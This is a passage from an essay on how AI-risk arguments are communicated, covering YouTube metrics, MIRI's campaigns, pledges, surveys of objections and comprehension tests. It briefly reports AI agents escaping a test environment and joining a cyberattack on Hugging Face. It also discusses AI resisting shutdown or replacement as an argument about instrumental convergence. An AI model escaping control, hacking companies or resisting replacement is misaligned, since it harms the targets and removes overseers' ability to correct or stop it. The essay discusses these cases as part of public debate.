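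Others objected to using Miles as the standard for fidelity. When Chen and Abramovitch published the estimate in a newsletter, a reader suggested comparing channels with Anthropic's own videos instead, as an example of what the public would see if nobody funded independent creators. The host of the podcast Doom Debates, which ranked third from the bottom, complained that young channels were ranked before they had time to grow. Abramovitch had deliberately left out future growth because every creator would argue for a generous forecast.

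### Counting emails instead

When Abramovitch defended long videos, he said that what a donor really wants is thought, career changes, protests, and letters to the government. Trazzi took him at his word. If action is the goal, he argued, the top of the list should be Siliconversations, an animation channel that wasn't on it. Its video *This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You* shows viewers how to email their representatives with a tool that ControlAI built. Viewers sent more than 2,000 emails, from 80,000 views at most:

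2,000 ÷ 80,000 = 2.5 per cent.

A video by ControlAI and Rational Animations had 1.4 million views. At the same rate of emails per view as the video by Siliconversations, a smaller channel, it would have produced 35,000 emails. Trazzi understood from people at both organisations that it had led to far fewer emails than the Siliconversations video. He thinks this is because Siliconversations spent the whole video asking people to write, instead of explaining AI risk and leaving a link underneath.

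Trazzi proposed replacing viewer-minutes with

views × Qa × Qf × Qm × successful requests per view × Qn × Qo,

where Qn measures how neglected a type of video is and Qo how original it is. This makes action part of the score, but adds two more judgements. It also undervalues people like the three who credited Miles with their careers, who may have taken years to decide and never clicked a link. Trazzi acknowledges this, and suggests comparing podcasts with podcasts and clips with clips, as different stages in drawing people in.

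An email is also weak evidence of comprehension, because a viewer can send one in 17 seconds with a tool that makes it easy.

### Watching is not learning

A platform can record plays, departures and clicks, but not whether viewers could explain the argument to somebody else. One commenter, who makes interactive training videos, thought a more accurate title for Abramovitch and Chen's work would refer to the cost per view. He runs an AI workshop and asks participants before and after it how important the AI revolution is. The share who compare it to the evolution of humans rises from about 10 per cent to about 40. He did at least survey participants, though the result shows a change in belief rather than comprehension, and he was describing his own product.

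Video makers could do something similar on YouTube, where people have already made films that let viewers choose what happens next. After explaining instrumental convergence, for example, the presenter could describe a delivery robot and ask what it might do when someone reaches for its off switch. Viewers who choose "nothing, because nobody programmed it to be afraid" could be sent to a short scene that explains the step they missed.

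Comments give some clues in the meantime. A recurring complaint among the 35,000 comments on the *AI 2027* video was that language models are only "prediction tools" and can't become superintelligent. These viewers rejected the second link in the argument, that machines can come to have more general ability than people, and most of the story depends on that link. But there was only about one comment for every 250 views, and someone who got lost after two minutes is unlikely to have commented.

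### Training new video makers

Chen introduced the estimate by mentioning that Manifund, which had funded several AI safety videos, might run a fellowship for creators at Mox. Mox then published a plan to pay twenty people for three months of full-time work, on the grounds that each dollar spent on AI safety videos yields about 120 viewer-minutes. But that figure is an average for existing channels. One commenter had warned that any assessment of video-making as a whole must also count the attempts that collapsed or never found an audience, and a fellowship for beginners should expect many of these. Abramovitch had also said that he was measuring the average return per dollar, not the return on an additional dollar.

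The plan led to the Frame Fellowship, which Chen founded with Akshyae Singh. *The Frame Fellowship* advertised an eight-week programme in San Francisco with flights, housing, a stipend and mentors such as Miles. *The Quest To Find The Next Big Communicators In AI Safety* (Singh, 2026) reports that more than 150 people applied and 11 took part from January to March 2026. The fellows produced over 260 pieces, which drew an estimated 7 million views, or about 27,000 each. Mateus De Sousa's average rose from 20,000 views per video to 200,000, and 60 per cent of the fellows found funding or contracts afterwards. Trazzi, another fellow, organised a protest of more than 200 people outside three AI companies.

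Singh gives no total cost, so Frame can't be compared with the figure of 120 minutes per dollar. The views may also include videos on other subjects, because fellows had to devote only 60 per cent of their output to AI's effects on society, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Singh's main lesson was to concentrate on what fellows put in, such as more videos and quicker feedback, and trust that results will follow. He also found eight weeks too short. The second round ran for ten, from 7 September to 15 November 2026, and *Meet the Fellows* (2026) introduces its 14 members. They include a former CNBC correspondent, an investigative journalist, and a software engineer who left Oracle to make long technical explainers. Several were due to work with research or campaign groups that have findings to explain but few people who can explain them on camera.

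Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* (2026) describes a much looser experiment. Nearly 60 people lived rent-free at a conference centre in Berkeley that July if they each posted a video of at least 15 seconds by midnight every day. Anyone who missed a deadline had to leave. MIRI paid part of the cost, but the videos didn't have to mention AI, and the organisers worked hard to convince people of this. They hoped that creators who were free to be themselves would build loyal audiences and take up the subject if they became interested in it. keltan, an organiser who works for MIRI, hoped for more views per dollar than advertising would have bought.

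By that standard, any popular video counts as a success. The most viewed video in the bootcamp's feed was a joke about a woman who has texted her ex-boyfriend. One of the biggest hits about AI, with more than 6 million views, corrected false claims about how much water data centres use, which has little to do with an intelligence explosion. Both videos would score lower under Abramovitch's fidelity and alignment weights, flawed as those weights are. Most participants had no hit, but one fashion creator with 1.3 million followers started posting about AI security, which was the kind of change the organisers wanted.

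The video essayist CJ the X, who mentored the group, warned that the public might see it as propaganda by people from Silicon Valley. The organisers said videos arguing against the risk were welcome, but Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of videos and found none that did. Funders can partly answer this criticism by being open about their role. The Future of Life Institute's Digital Media Accelerator pays creators to cover AI risk and requires them to disclose its support. It had funded 30 projects by April 2026 and, according to its application form, planned to spend $100,000 a month.

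## Mass campaigns: books, adverts, pledges and popular creators

Unlike an FAQ, which people open because they already have a question, a mass campaign reaches people who are waiting for a film to start or scrolling towards something else. It may hold their attention for half a minute, which allows 75 words at an ordinary speaking pace of 150 words a minute. That is too few to give a reason for each of the six links in the argument. A campaigner can give just one reason, or use a slogan that relies on the credibility of experts, the appeal of celebrities or a fear the audience already has.

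A slogan can still lead someone to the argument if they can easily find more to read. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* divides MIRI's output into "rock", such as books and web pages that stay useful for years, and "wave", such as interviews and social media posts that follow the news. Someone might hear about the danger on a talk show, look up the website, and then subscribe to a newsletter. MIRI did not always think this kind of public outreach was worth the effort.

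### Why MIRI gave up public outreach and returned to it

For its first twelve years, MIRI concentrated on building a movement, mainly through LessWrong and an annual conference called the Singularity Summit. In the *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Muehlhauser declared "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research", because MIRI now had enough supporters to hire researchers from. The following April, MIRI (2013) said it was also cutting back on outreach because it wasn't clear that more would achieve much, and because institutes at Oxford and Cambridge had begun to do the same work with a prestige that MIRI couldn't match.

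MIRI's *2013 in Review* compares direct outreach, which presents the danger, with indirect outreach, which teaches ideas that might prepare people for it. Some of its figures are rough, and its audience sizes are guesses from memory.

| Effort | Reach | What MIRI saw follow |
|---|---|---|
| Talks at two universities and three technology companies | About 145 people | No specific evidence of value |
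| Talks at a conference on effective altruism | About 50 people | Some donations |
| A review of a popular book on AI risk | About 8,500 page views | At least 20 copies sold |
| 2,500 paperbacks of the opening of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction | 100 to 400 people a month going on to read the rest online | The story was the commonest first contact among new donors and researchers |

MIRI blamed "inferential distance", the many missing steps between what an audience already believes and the claim it is hearing. In earlier years, when Yudkowsky put basic arguments such as instrumental convergence to people interested in future technology, their replies read like free association. He then wrote essays and fiction about clear thinking, and MIRI found those readers more likely to do something useful. The comparison is a little unfair to the talks, because a story that gained hundreds of readers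 a month would turn up more often among new donors even if each reader was less likely to give than someone who had heard a talk.

MIRI changed course again in 2023. It gave three reasons in its 2024 strategy update: its hopes for a technical solution had fallen, GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and the public had been more receptive to the arguments than expected. An article by Yudkowsky was the most-visited page on *TIME*'s website for a week. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, opened a forum on AI by asking everyone present for their estimate of the probability that AI would end in disaster, or p(doom).

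None of these reasons was that the explanations had improved. Chatbots had shown millions of people a machine that could hold a conversation, which probably did more than any talk to make advanced AI seem plausible. Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, disagreed with the new priorities. She thought MIRI could do more by giving regulators and AI companies technical evidence than by making philosophical arguments to the public.

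In 2024 MIRI said it would leave protests to other groups, but it now invites visitors to its website to pledge to march in Washington if 100,000 others also pledge.

### One sentence from the experts

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as "pandemics and nuclear war". The researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. More than 700 researchers and public figures have signed it, according to MIRI's campaign site *Do not accept*.

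The sentence includes no reason to believe in the risk and no request for the reader to act. A newcomer learns from it only that the worry isn't confined to cranks. Leaving out the reasons probably helped, because people who feared different things could all sign.

But campaigners who quote the statement tend to add claims it doesn't make. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* opens with the headline "Top experts say AI poses an extinction risk on par with nuclear war". The signers had said that both risks deserve priority, which doesn't imply that they are equally large. On *Do not accept*, MIRI displays the statement under the claim that AI "will very likely kill everyone", although the signers gave no probability. *The Problem*, MIRI's long online introduction (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), reports that Hinton has suggested a 10 per cent chance within 20 years and, on another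 occasion, a risk of more than 50 per cent.

### The book and the film

A book has room to explain the reasoning behind a warning. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in theirs that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, everyone will die. They put much of the detail in an online supplement. According to *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, the book reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, and interviews with the pair drew millions of views. Its endorsers ranged from Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon and included Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank.

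Most people who came across *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* probably didn't read it. They saw an interview, a famous name on the cover, or the title, which gives the conclusion without the argument. According to an anniversary post about the book, Representative Brad Sherman held it up in Congress in January 2026, which showed anyone watching that a congressman took it seriously.

The book's place on the bestseller list is also a poor guide to how many new people it reached. MIRI (2026) told its newsletter readers that the book might never have made the list without their help, so some of the sales came from people who already agreed with it. MIRI then asked them to support a documentary, *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, by buying tickets for its opening on 26 March 2026 and telling others. It thought the film was as valuable as the book for alerting the public, especially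 if it did well at the box office. The film's title, which combines "apocalypse" and "optimist", is more hopeful than the book's.

MIRI says that strangers and friends now seem more aware of the issue, and that members of Congress have told it the book influenced them. These are the impressions of people who promoted the book, and frequent news coverage of AI that year may also have raised awareness. MIRI acknowledged it was too early to be confident. It hoped to hire someone in 2026 to measure which arguments work.

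### September 2026

On 9 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had left Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention over the following days, which grew when the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, though he judged current models low-risk.

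Coxon's warning was close to the original idea of an intelligence explosion. The AI-written summary in *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), from the OECD's AI incident monitor, describes his fear of a race towards "self-improving superintelligent systems". It adds that Anthropic's alignment lead admitted the company has no clear way to align such systems.

Giving up a job is better evidence of sincerity than signing a statement, but it doesn't explain how AI would kill anyone, and people evidently wanted to know. Within four days, the consumer technology site Tom's Guide had published *How AI 'Could kill us all'*, which opened with "Suddenly, everyone is talking about AI killing us" and promised a breakdown of Coxon's warning.

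MIRI already had a long explanation in book form, and on 16 September, the book's anniversary, it began giving away 1,000 electronic copies. That is few compared with the "millions of people" whom Tom's Guide described as worried that week.

Attention also differs from salience, which is how high an issue ranks among the problems people name as important. Two months later, Wiblin (2026), who works at 80,000 Hours, wrote in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already thought AI was advancing dangerously fast. He argued that the issue still had to become extremely important to them.

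### An advert in the form of terms and conditions

In November 2026 MIRI launched *Do not accept* with the agency Don't Panic. The campaign consists of a website, outdoor adverts in New York and a short film that MIRI planned to show in cinemas. Its premise is that AI companies have signed everybody up to terms that nobody agreed to. Visitors to the site can read the terms and add their names to refuse them.

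| Term | Evidence that MIRI offers | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AIs are already escaping control | About 1,200 OpenAI agents set up their own message board during a test, and around 700 joined an attack on the company Hugging Face | Whether such systems could defeat people who were trying to stop them |
| The companies don't understand how AI works | MIRI compares training with animal breeding | Whether the result is dangerous, since breeders have often made animals tamer |
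| The companies keep breaking safety promises | Ten cases, including Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind, which it dropped in 2026 | What AI would do, as opposed to whom to trust |
| AI will very likely kill everyone | The 2023 statement comes first | How, and how likely |
| Nobody can stop, because a rival might build it first | A film about a treaty, with sources on nuclear arms control | Whether countries could check that others were complying |

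For the second term, MIRI also quotes Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the design behind today's language models. In a technical paper, he wrote of some new variants of that design, "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence". People do understand little of what goes on inside these models, but a newcomer may not realise that Shazeer was joking about a much narrower question, which was why certain small changes to the design improved results.

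In *rcc's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user called rcc is glad that MIRI is paying for a campaign but doubts that the advert will convince anyone new to the subject. The post first complains that MIRI doesn't define superintelligence in the film or even on the website, so viewers might confuse it with "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's new name for AI in general.

The other main complaint is that nothing in the film connects superintelligence to human extinction. An emotional appeal normally shows people something bad that is happening and asks them to help stop it. Here the bad thing is extinction, but the request is to oppose superintelligence. Without a connection between the two, the emotion can persuade viewers only that extinction would be bad, which they already knew. rcc imagined a similar advert that announces that scientists are trying to kill you and gives a website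 address, which few people would visit to find out why.

Caleb Biddulph replied that plenty of people already distrust AI companies and know from *The Terminator* that AI might kill everyone. He thought the term "artificial superintelligence" was fairly self-explanatory, and said that many people respond better when emotion comes before argument. Seth Herd thought any advertising was better than none, because the absence of adverts suggests that hardly anyone cares. rcc agreed that emotion was a good approach but disagreed that viewers would make the connection, since most people's idea of AI comes from bad helpdesk chatbots and jokes about AI's mistakes.

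Both sides were guessing about viewers. Cheng and colleagues' survey of metaphors gives rcc some support, since few Americans compared AI to a robot, but the survey ended two years before the attack on Hugging Face. Viewers who expect a Terminator may also stop worrying once they learn that chatbots don't hate people.

Herd came close to solving the problem while defending the advert. He called the issue intuitive because it comes down to building something smarter than you that doesn't always do what you want. An actor could say that in about five seconds, and it defines superintelligence well enough for a cinema audience while giving them a reason to worry. It doesn't explain why a disobedient machine would kill people, but it would supply much of the link that rcc found missing.

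MIRI had reason to be wary of emotion. In 2024 it had chosen to be blunt partly because it thought audiences "know when they're being manipulated". A commenter on *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)* suggested, as a compromise, keeping feelings out of deciding what is true but using "human warmth and connection" when asking the world to respond. The advert has that warmth, but most of MIRI's analysis is on the website instead.

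### A pledge from YouTube

The #TeamHuman campaign relies on creators the audience already likes. Those who sign its *Keep Humans in Control of AI* agree that AI "is moving faster than our ability to control it" and call for a global slowdown through international agreements. The organisers say the creators behind the campaign have more than 300 million subscribers. Mark Rober, who makes engineering videos, has 83.1 million of these, and the animation channel Kurzgesagt has 25.6 million.

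The total counts subscriptions rather than people. If the average fan followed three of the channels, 300 million subscriptions would come from 100 million people, many of whom would never see a video about the pledge. The total also doesn't measure how many people signed.

Team Human presents the problem as a list of questions. The list starts with fake content, scams and artists competing with copies of themselves, and ends with AI-designed pandemics, killer robots and human extinction. The closest it comes to an argument is that companies are racing to build a technology they admit they don't fully understand. It doesn't explain how that would lead to extinction, and only links to the 2023 statement.

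Team Human explains its solution more fully. Advanced AI needs specialised chips, so governments could track these chips as they track the ingredients of nuclear weapons. The United States, China and other countries would have to slow down together, with an international watchdog to check on them. Team Human cites nuclear treaties, the recovery of the ozone layer and the end of smallpox as proof that countries can cooperate. These examples show that agreements can work once governments accept that the danger is real. With smallpox, the danger was already obvious because the disease had killed hundreds of millions of people.

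The creators' reasons for signing vary. Joseph's Machines, a channel about elaborate contraptions, cites the AI models that escaped their test environment in July 2026 and hacked a real company. Lindsay Nikole signed to protect the environment and worries about critical thinking and creativity. Jenny Hoyos wants to fight AI-made misinformation, which existing models can produce and a slowdown wouldn't remove. A large number of signatures would show lawmakers that many people want AI to slow down, but not that they understand or accept the case about superintelligence.

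Someone who has no idea what to do about superintelligence can sign the pledge in a minute by giving a name, an email address, a country and a postcode. The Center for AI Safety promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels in autumn 2026, and it can use the postcodes to send each signature to the signer's own representative.

### Asking people to pass it on

Wiblin suggests that people go beyond signing by telling friends and family about their worries, posting about them, and contacting their representatives in writing or in person. He argues that people judge which views are reasonable by listening to those they trust, and he recommends several videos to share with friends and family, including one from Kurzgesagt. If he is right that most people already agree but don't treat the issue as urgent, hearing about it from a friend or relative may achieve more than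 another explanation.

Katja Grace, who runs surveys of AI researchers, took this further by proposing a group called Firebell. In *Memo* (Grace, 2026), she describes it as a "giant human fire-alarm" whose members would endorse one statement, that AI is a dire threat and an emergency, and then make noise about it. They might talk to relatives at Thanksgiving, wear bell earrings, or ring bells across a city at eight every evening. A single simple statement would be less likely to change as it spread.

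But a fire alarm works because everyone who hears it knows what fire does. Anyone who asks what a bell at eight o'clock is for will need a member who can explain.

Gates (2026) argues in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that such groups have little money, and that grassroots campaigning may be the most underfunded part of AI safety relative to its urgency and potential. The post is partly an appeal by people who would benefit, since Gates founded a campaign group and most of the groups listed wrote their own descriptions.

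### Fear-mongering and hype

Campaigns like these attract suspicion about the motives behind them. *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, a letter from DeepLearning.AI, Andrew Ng's education company, expresses deep disagreement with people who sincerely fear extinction, but respect for their honesty. It criticises organisations that survey the public to find whatever message will turn people against AI, politicians who want to alarm voters, and individuals after attention or money. It also accuses companies of spreading alarm to advertise how powerful their technology is, or to win regulations that suit them.

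Some of this criticism applies more to AI companies than to MIRI. A company head who signs a statement about extinction may be sincere, but is also telling customers that the product is extraordinarily powerful. MIRI has no AI product to sell, and the worldwide halt it wants would stop even the largest companies. It also spent far more on producing and promoting the book than the book earned. Coxon had given up a job at one of the companies he was accused of advertising, although a viral resignation does bring attention.

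The complaint about testing messages is harder to dismiss. Good teachers find out which true explanations people understand, and MIRI's plan to measure its arguments may be no more than that. Testing becomes a problem when an organisation chooses a message because it alarms people rather than because it is important to the argument. Team Human could face this criticism because it recruits people worried about scams and fake content into a campaign to slow down the most advanced AI. Its organisers could answer that these harms are real and that they openly list extinction alongside them.

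Wiblin makes a similar accusation against the other side. He says that somebody is paying for networks of fake accounts on X to make it look to journalists and politicians as if most people oppose regulation, though he admits that nobody knows for certain who. The more honest side could still be wrong about AI, but people who have seen only a slogan have little besides the honesty of its backers to judge it by.

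## What people misunderstand, and which explanations they follow

The 2023 statement on extinction gives no reasons, so people who reject it have to supply their own. To find out what those reasons were, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, showed the statement to 1,101 American adults soon after it came out and asked them to explain briefly why they agreed or disagreed. Two researchers then sorted the answers of the 342 people who disagreed into themes, and one answer could count under several.

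| Reason for rejecting the statement | Share of the 342 | Missing step or disagreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36 per cent | Mostly disagreement |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4 per cent | Impossible to tell from a bare denial |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6 per cent | Some of each |
| Humans will stay in control | 8.8 per cent | Mostly a missing step |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8 per cent | Mostly disagreement |
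| AI is too limited to do harm | 5 per cent | Mostly a missing step |
| The danger is science fiction | 2.9 per cent | Impossible to tell |
| AI has no body | 0.6 per cent (two people) | A missing step |

The last column is a judgement, and readers could dispute several entries. The percentages come from Rethink Priorities and describe only the people who disagreed. One admirer of the study thought it showed that just 23 per cent of the public doubt that AI could cause extinction, and David Moss, who wrote it, had to correct the mistake. The 23.4 per cent are about 80 people, or 7 per cent of everyone who answered.

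### Sorting the objections

The missing steps are clearest in the answers about control. Several people wrote that AI will do only what humans program it to do. Like the critic of the *Singularity FAQ* in 2011, they need an explanation of how training works. Another person said they did not understand why nobody could just shut off the computer, a question that the argument from instrumental convergence addresses. But the same theme includes people who thought AI would be safe as long as governments regulated it. They may have followed the whole argument and have more faith in governments.

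Some of the people who thought AI was too limited to do harm said that it has no emotions and so no reason to take over. It is easy to explain that a system can pursue a goal without emotions, since a chess program defends its king without feeling anything.

"Not yet" is harder to classify. Someone who forecasts no danger from AI for a century can still understand every step in the argument. Others only pointed to what AI couldn't do in 2023, including one who couldn't get Siri to take down a text message reliably. Moss found it striking that many people treated the weakness of current AI as if it settled the question. It does so only if AI also won't become dangerous soon and people will have time to react once it does. The intelligence explosion is an argument against both assumptions, so someone who says "not yet" without giving a further reason may never have come across it.

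People who put other problems first often named climate change. Among the objectors, 43.3 per cent of the younger half gave this kind of reason, compared with 27.8 per cent of the older half. Many were objecting to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. A priority "alongside" those risks could be equally important, roughly in the same class, or just one item on a long list. People who took it to mean "equally important" might still support doing something about AI. ControlAI's headline about nuclear war allows only that reading.

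At most 49 people gave answers about control, limited ability or the lack of a body. Persuading all of them would still leave nearly 300 objectors. The true number of people missing a step in the argument is probably higher, though, because the researchers counted only what people wrote, and someone who wrote "AI won't cause extinction" could have had almost any reason.

People may also object for reasons they don't know about. Moss warns that they may make up an explanation after the fact, or hold several objections, each enough on its own. A commenter suspected that most people go by what others like them believe, and that too many of those warning about AI are "nerdy white men". Moss replied that in Rethink Priorities' surveys, women supported pausing AI research more than men did, the reverse of what this theory predicts.

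The only way to find out whether a missing premise is what keeps someone from agreeing is to supply it and see whether they then agree. Rethink Priorities recommended experiments of this kind.

### What AI experts have heard of

People who build AI systems for a living don't always know the argument either. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and only about one in ten replied. People interested in safety may have been more likely to answer, and most of the few safety researchers in the sample came through the fellowship that funded the survey.

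The experts rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety:

| Idea | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 33 per cent | 47 per cent |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) | 58 per cent | 23 per cent |
| Instrumental convergence | 63 per cent | 21 per cent |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77 per cent | 8 per cent |

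Field's summary wrongly gives 21 per cent as the share who had "heard of" instrumental convergence. That is the share who claimed to know it at least fairly well. Many of the others had heard the name but knew nothing more.

Of the experts, 51 per cent agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what "instrumental convergence" means. Many of them must have reached this view without knowing the term. And since the experts rated their own familiarity, some who claimed to know the term might have struggled to explain it.

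Experts who knew AI safety terms worried more. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 per cent thought people could always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But the same pattern would also appear if people who were already worried then read the research, as safety researchers presumably did.

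An experiment can separate the two explanations, and Field's survey contained a small one. Each expert read one of four passages, chosen at random, and rated nine statements about AI before and after:

- Stuart Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine", a summary of the alignment problem by the co-author of a leading AI textbook.
- Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an older warning that is mostly about other technologies.
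- Part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", a vivid account of the near future.
- A *WIRED* article on preventing the misuse of AI, which mentions neither human-level AI nor extinction and served as the baseline.

Readers became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the passages had about the same effect. Field takes this as a sign that experts have settled world views and see AI as either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent. The experiment is too small to support that, because only 87 people reached the last part of the survey. With about 22 people per passage, only a very large difference would have been detectable.

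Russell's passage got the best rating for being plausible and convincing. When asked what they had found implausible, some experts gave answers that showed they had followed the reasoning. One objected to extending a trend line into the future, because doing that with the shrinking of transistors would predict transistors smaller than physics allows. This expert wants evidence that the trend will continue rather than a fuller explanation of the argument.

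### What researchers like to read

Field also draws on work by Vael Gates, who interviewed about a hundred AI experts in 2022 and reported that machine-learning researchers prefer technical material by their peers to philosophy. The same preference appeared in a pilot study that year, before most people had used a chatbot. In the study, 28 researchers who had published at major conferences rated eight introductions to AI safety from 1 to 7 on how much they liked each one, how much they agreed with it and how informative they found it.

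Jacob Steinhardt's blog series *More Is Different for AI* ranked first overall. Cotra's essay about the child who inherits a company ranked above only a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on AI that seeks power. People already concerned about AI tend to admire both the essay and the talk. The researchers complained about philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear, and wanted empirical evidence.

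This is useful to anyone choosing what to send a machine-learning researcher, but the survey measured taste. Steinhardt says very little about existential risk, and several people pointed out when the results appeared that readers can easily agree with an author who hasn't claimed anything they would dispute. A good article on an unrelated subject could have won by these measures. Ratings also depend on which other pieces are included. Russell's essay finished in the middle of the eight here, but later came top in Field's survey, where the other pieces were by Joy, Aschenbrenner and *WIRED*.

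Nobody asked the 28 researchers to explain what they had read. Cotra's essay might have done better on such a test, because a reader can dislike its story about an eight-year-old and still remember why a trial period wouldn't expose a schemer.

### How to test for comprehension

No published study seems to have set out to measure how well people understand an explanation of AI risk. Hou and colleagues came closest, but they used their comprehension questions only to screen people out. The answers of the 85 participants they dropped would be the most useful to someone explaining AI risk. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked the audience of a talk at Harvard how likely they thought a catastrophe was, how sure they were and how much they had already heard about the subject, but didn't ask them what the argument was.

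Teachers have long had ways to check whether people understand an explanation. They can ask people to restate an idea in their own words, apply it to a case the explanation didn't mention, or find the mistake in someone else's reasoning, and they can ask again some weeks later. These methods can give different results for the same text. *Comprehension and learning from refutation and expository texts* reports an experiment in which students read about the physics of energy. One version of the text helped students learn more and draw more inferences than another, but they remembered no more of what it said, so a test of memory alone would have found no difference.

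Multiple-choice questions can also show where a reader went wrong, if each wrong option matches a known mistake. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer (2022), in *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, wrote nine questions about force, each with two correct options and two that would appeal to someone with a common misconception. This let them score each student's knowledge and misconceptions separately.

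Three questions along these lines might go as follows.

1. *In two or three sentences, explain why some people expect machines to go quickly from human ability to far beyond it. You don't have to agree with them.*

A good answer about the intelligence explosion mentions that machines could become better at designing machines, and that each better designer could then make an even better one. The answer "Computers keep getting faster" describes accelerating change, which is a different idea, and "It will become conscious" doesn't mention design.

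2. *An AI redesigns itself again and again, but each improvement is half the size of the one before. Does this lead to an intelligence explosion?*
   - (a) Yes, because the AI is improving itself.
   - (b) Yes, if it carries on for long enough.
   - (c) No, because all the improvements together never amount to more than twice the first.
   - (d) No, because a machine can't improve on its own design.

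The answer is (c), since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. Enthusiasts are likely to wrongly choose (a) or (b). Anyone who picks (d) has rejected the question's premise instead of reasoning from it.

3. *A museum has a very capable AI whose only goal is to keep the paintings at 19 degrees. A guard says it would never resist being replaced, because it has no feelings. What would someone who worries about AI say to him?*
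   - (a) It might develop feelings.
   - (b) Its makers probably programmed it to defend itself.
   - (c) If the museum replaces it, it can't keep the paintings at 19 degrees.
   - (d) It might come to hate the guard.

The answer is (c). The other three assume that a machine needs an emotion or an instruction before it will protect itself, as some of Rethink Priorities' objectors did.

People can answer all three questions without believing in an intelligence explosion, because each is about what follows from an assumption or what somebody else thinks. A separate question can cover their own estimate of its probability. Someone who answers all three correctly but puts the chance of an explosion at 1 per cent disagrees with the argument, while someone who gives the same estimate but gets the questions wrong may have missed a step. Someone who gets them wrong and says 90 per cent is showing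 what Yudkowsky called Apocalyptism.

People can get some answers right before reading anything, so the test needs a comparison group or a round before the explanation. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer's students scored nearly half the available knowledge marks before they saw any video. The later round should use new cases, because people may apply a correction at first and then stop. *Knowledge transfer in the context of refutation texts* describes three experiments in which readers had a false belief corrected and then read another text that brought the belief back to mind. The correction carried over when the second text came soon after the first, but not when more time had passed.

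### Feeling that you understand

Asking people whether they have understood, as the research group AI Impacts did in one survey, would be much cheaper, but research on other subjects suggests that they often can't tell.

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes an experiment in which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood how 48 things worked, such as zips and can openers. After trying to write step-by-step explanations of four of them, participants lowered their ratings. They had overrated their understanding of causal mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found the same overconfidence about devices across three studies with 607 people. An intelligence explosion is also a causal mechanism, so people who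 hear "AI builds better AI" may think they understand it until they try to explain why each step leads to the next.

Readers are also poor at telling which texts they have understood. Researchers measure this by correlating readers' judgements of their comprehension with their test results. A correlation of 1 would be perfect, and 0 would be no better than guessing. According to *Cross-linguistic effects of pre-reading prediction, cue encoding, and retrieval interval*, the average is around 0.25 to 0.27.

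Explaining something doesn't stop people from overestimating how well they understand it. In *Does increasing social presence enhance the effectiveness of writing explanations?*, students either recalled what they had studied or explained it in writing, in a chat or aloud. All four groups overestimated their understanding, by between 0.50 and 0.85 standard deviations. So when someone at a workshop explains the argument to a neighbour and feels that it went well, somebody else should check whether they understood it.

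Kulgemeyer and Wittwer's experiment is the most worrying for people who make videos. They showed 149 trainee primary-school teachers, most of whom knew little physics, one of two videos about force. Both lasted just over two minutes and had the same pictures, narrator and golf-ball example. One was correct, while the other taught two common mistakes, that a moving object has force stored inside it and that it stops when the force runs out.

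| | Correct video | Mistaken video |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge afterwards (0 to 1) | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Misconceptions afterwards (0 to 1) | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Belief that they had understood (1 is the strongest, 5 the weakest) | 1.71 | 1.66 |

Which video the trainees watched accounted for 48 per cent of the variation in their misconceptions, after controlling for their prior beliefs (partial η² = 0.477), but made no detectable difference to whether they thought they had understood. The subject was physics, and the mistakes were ones that everyday experience encourages. Everyday experience and films also encourage mistakes about AI, such as the idea that a machine must hate people to be dangerous. A video that left viewers with that idea could get as many grateful comments as one that corrected it.

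Kestin and Soares found that newcomers to the subject gained the most confidence in their estimates during the Harvard talk. The increase may reflect real understanding, but without a test nobody can tell whether it does or whether the confidence is misplaced, like the trainees' confidence about stored force.

### Naming the mistake

Most explanations give the correct account and leave readers to notice that it conflicts with what they thought before. A refutation text points out the conflict. It states the common mistake, says that it is wrong, and gives the correct account, usually with an explanation. For the commonest mistake about control, it might go like this:

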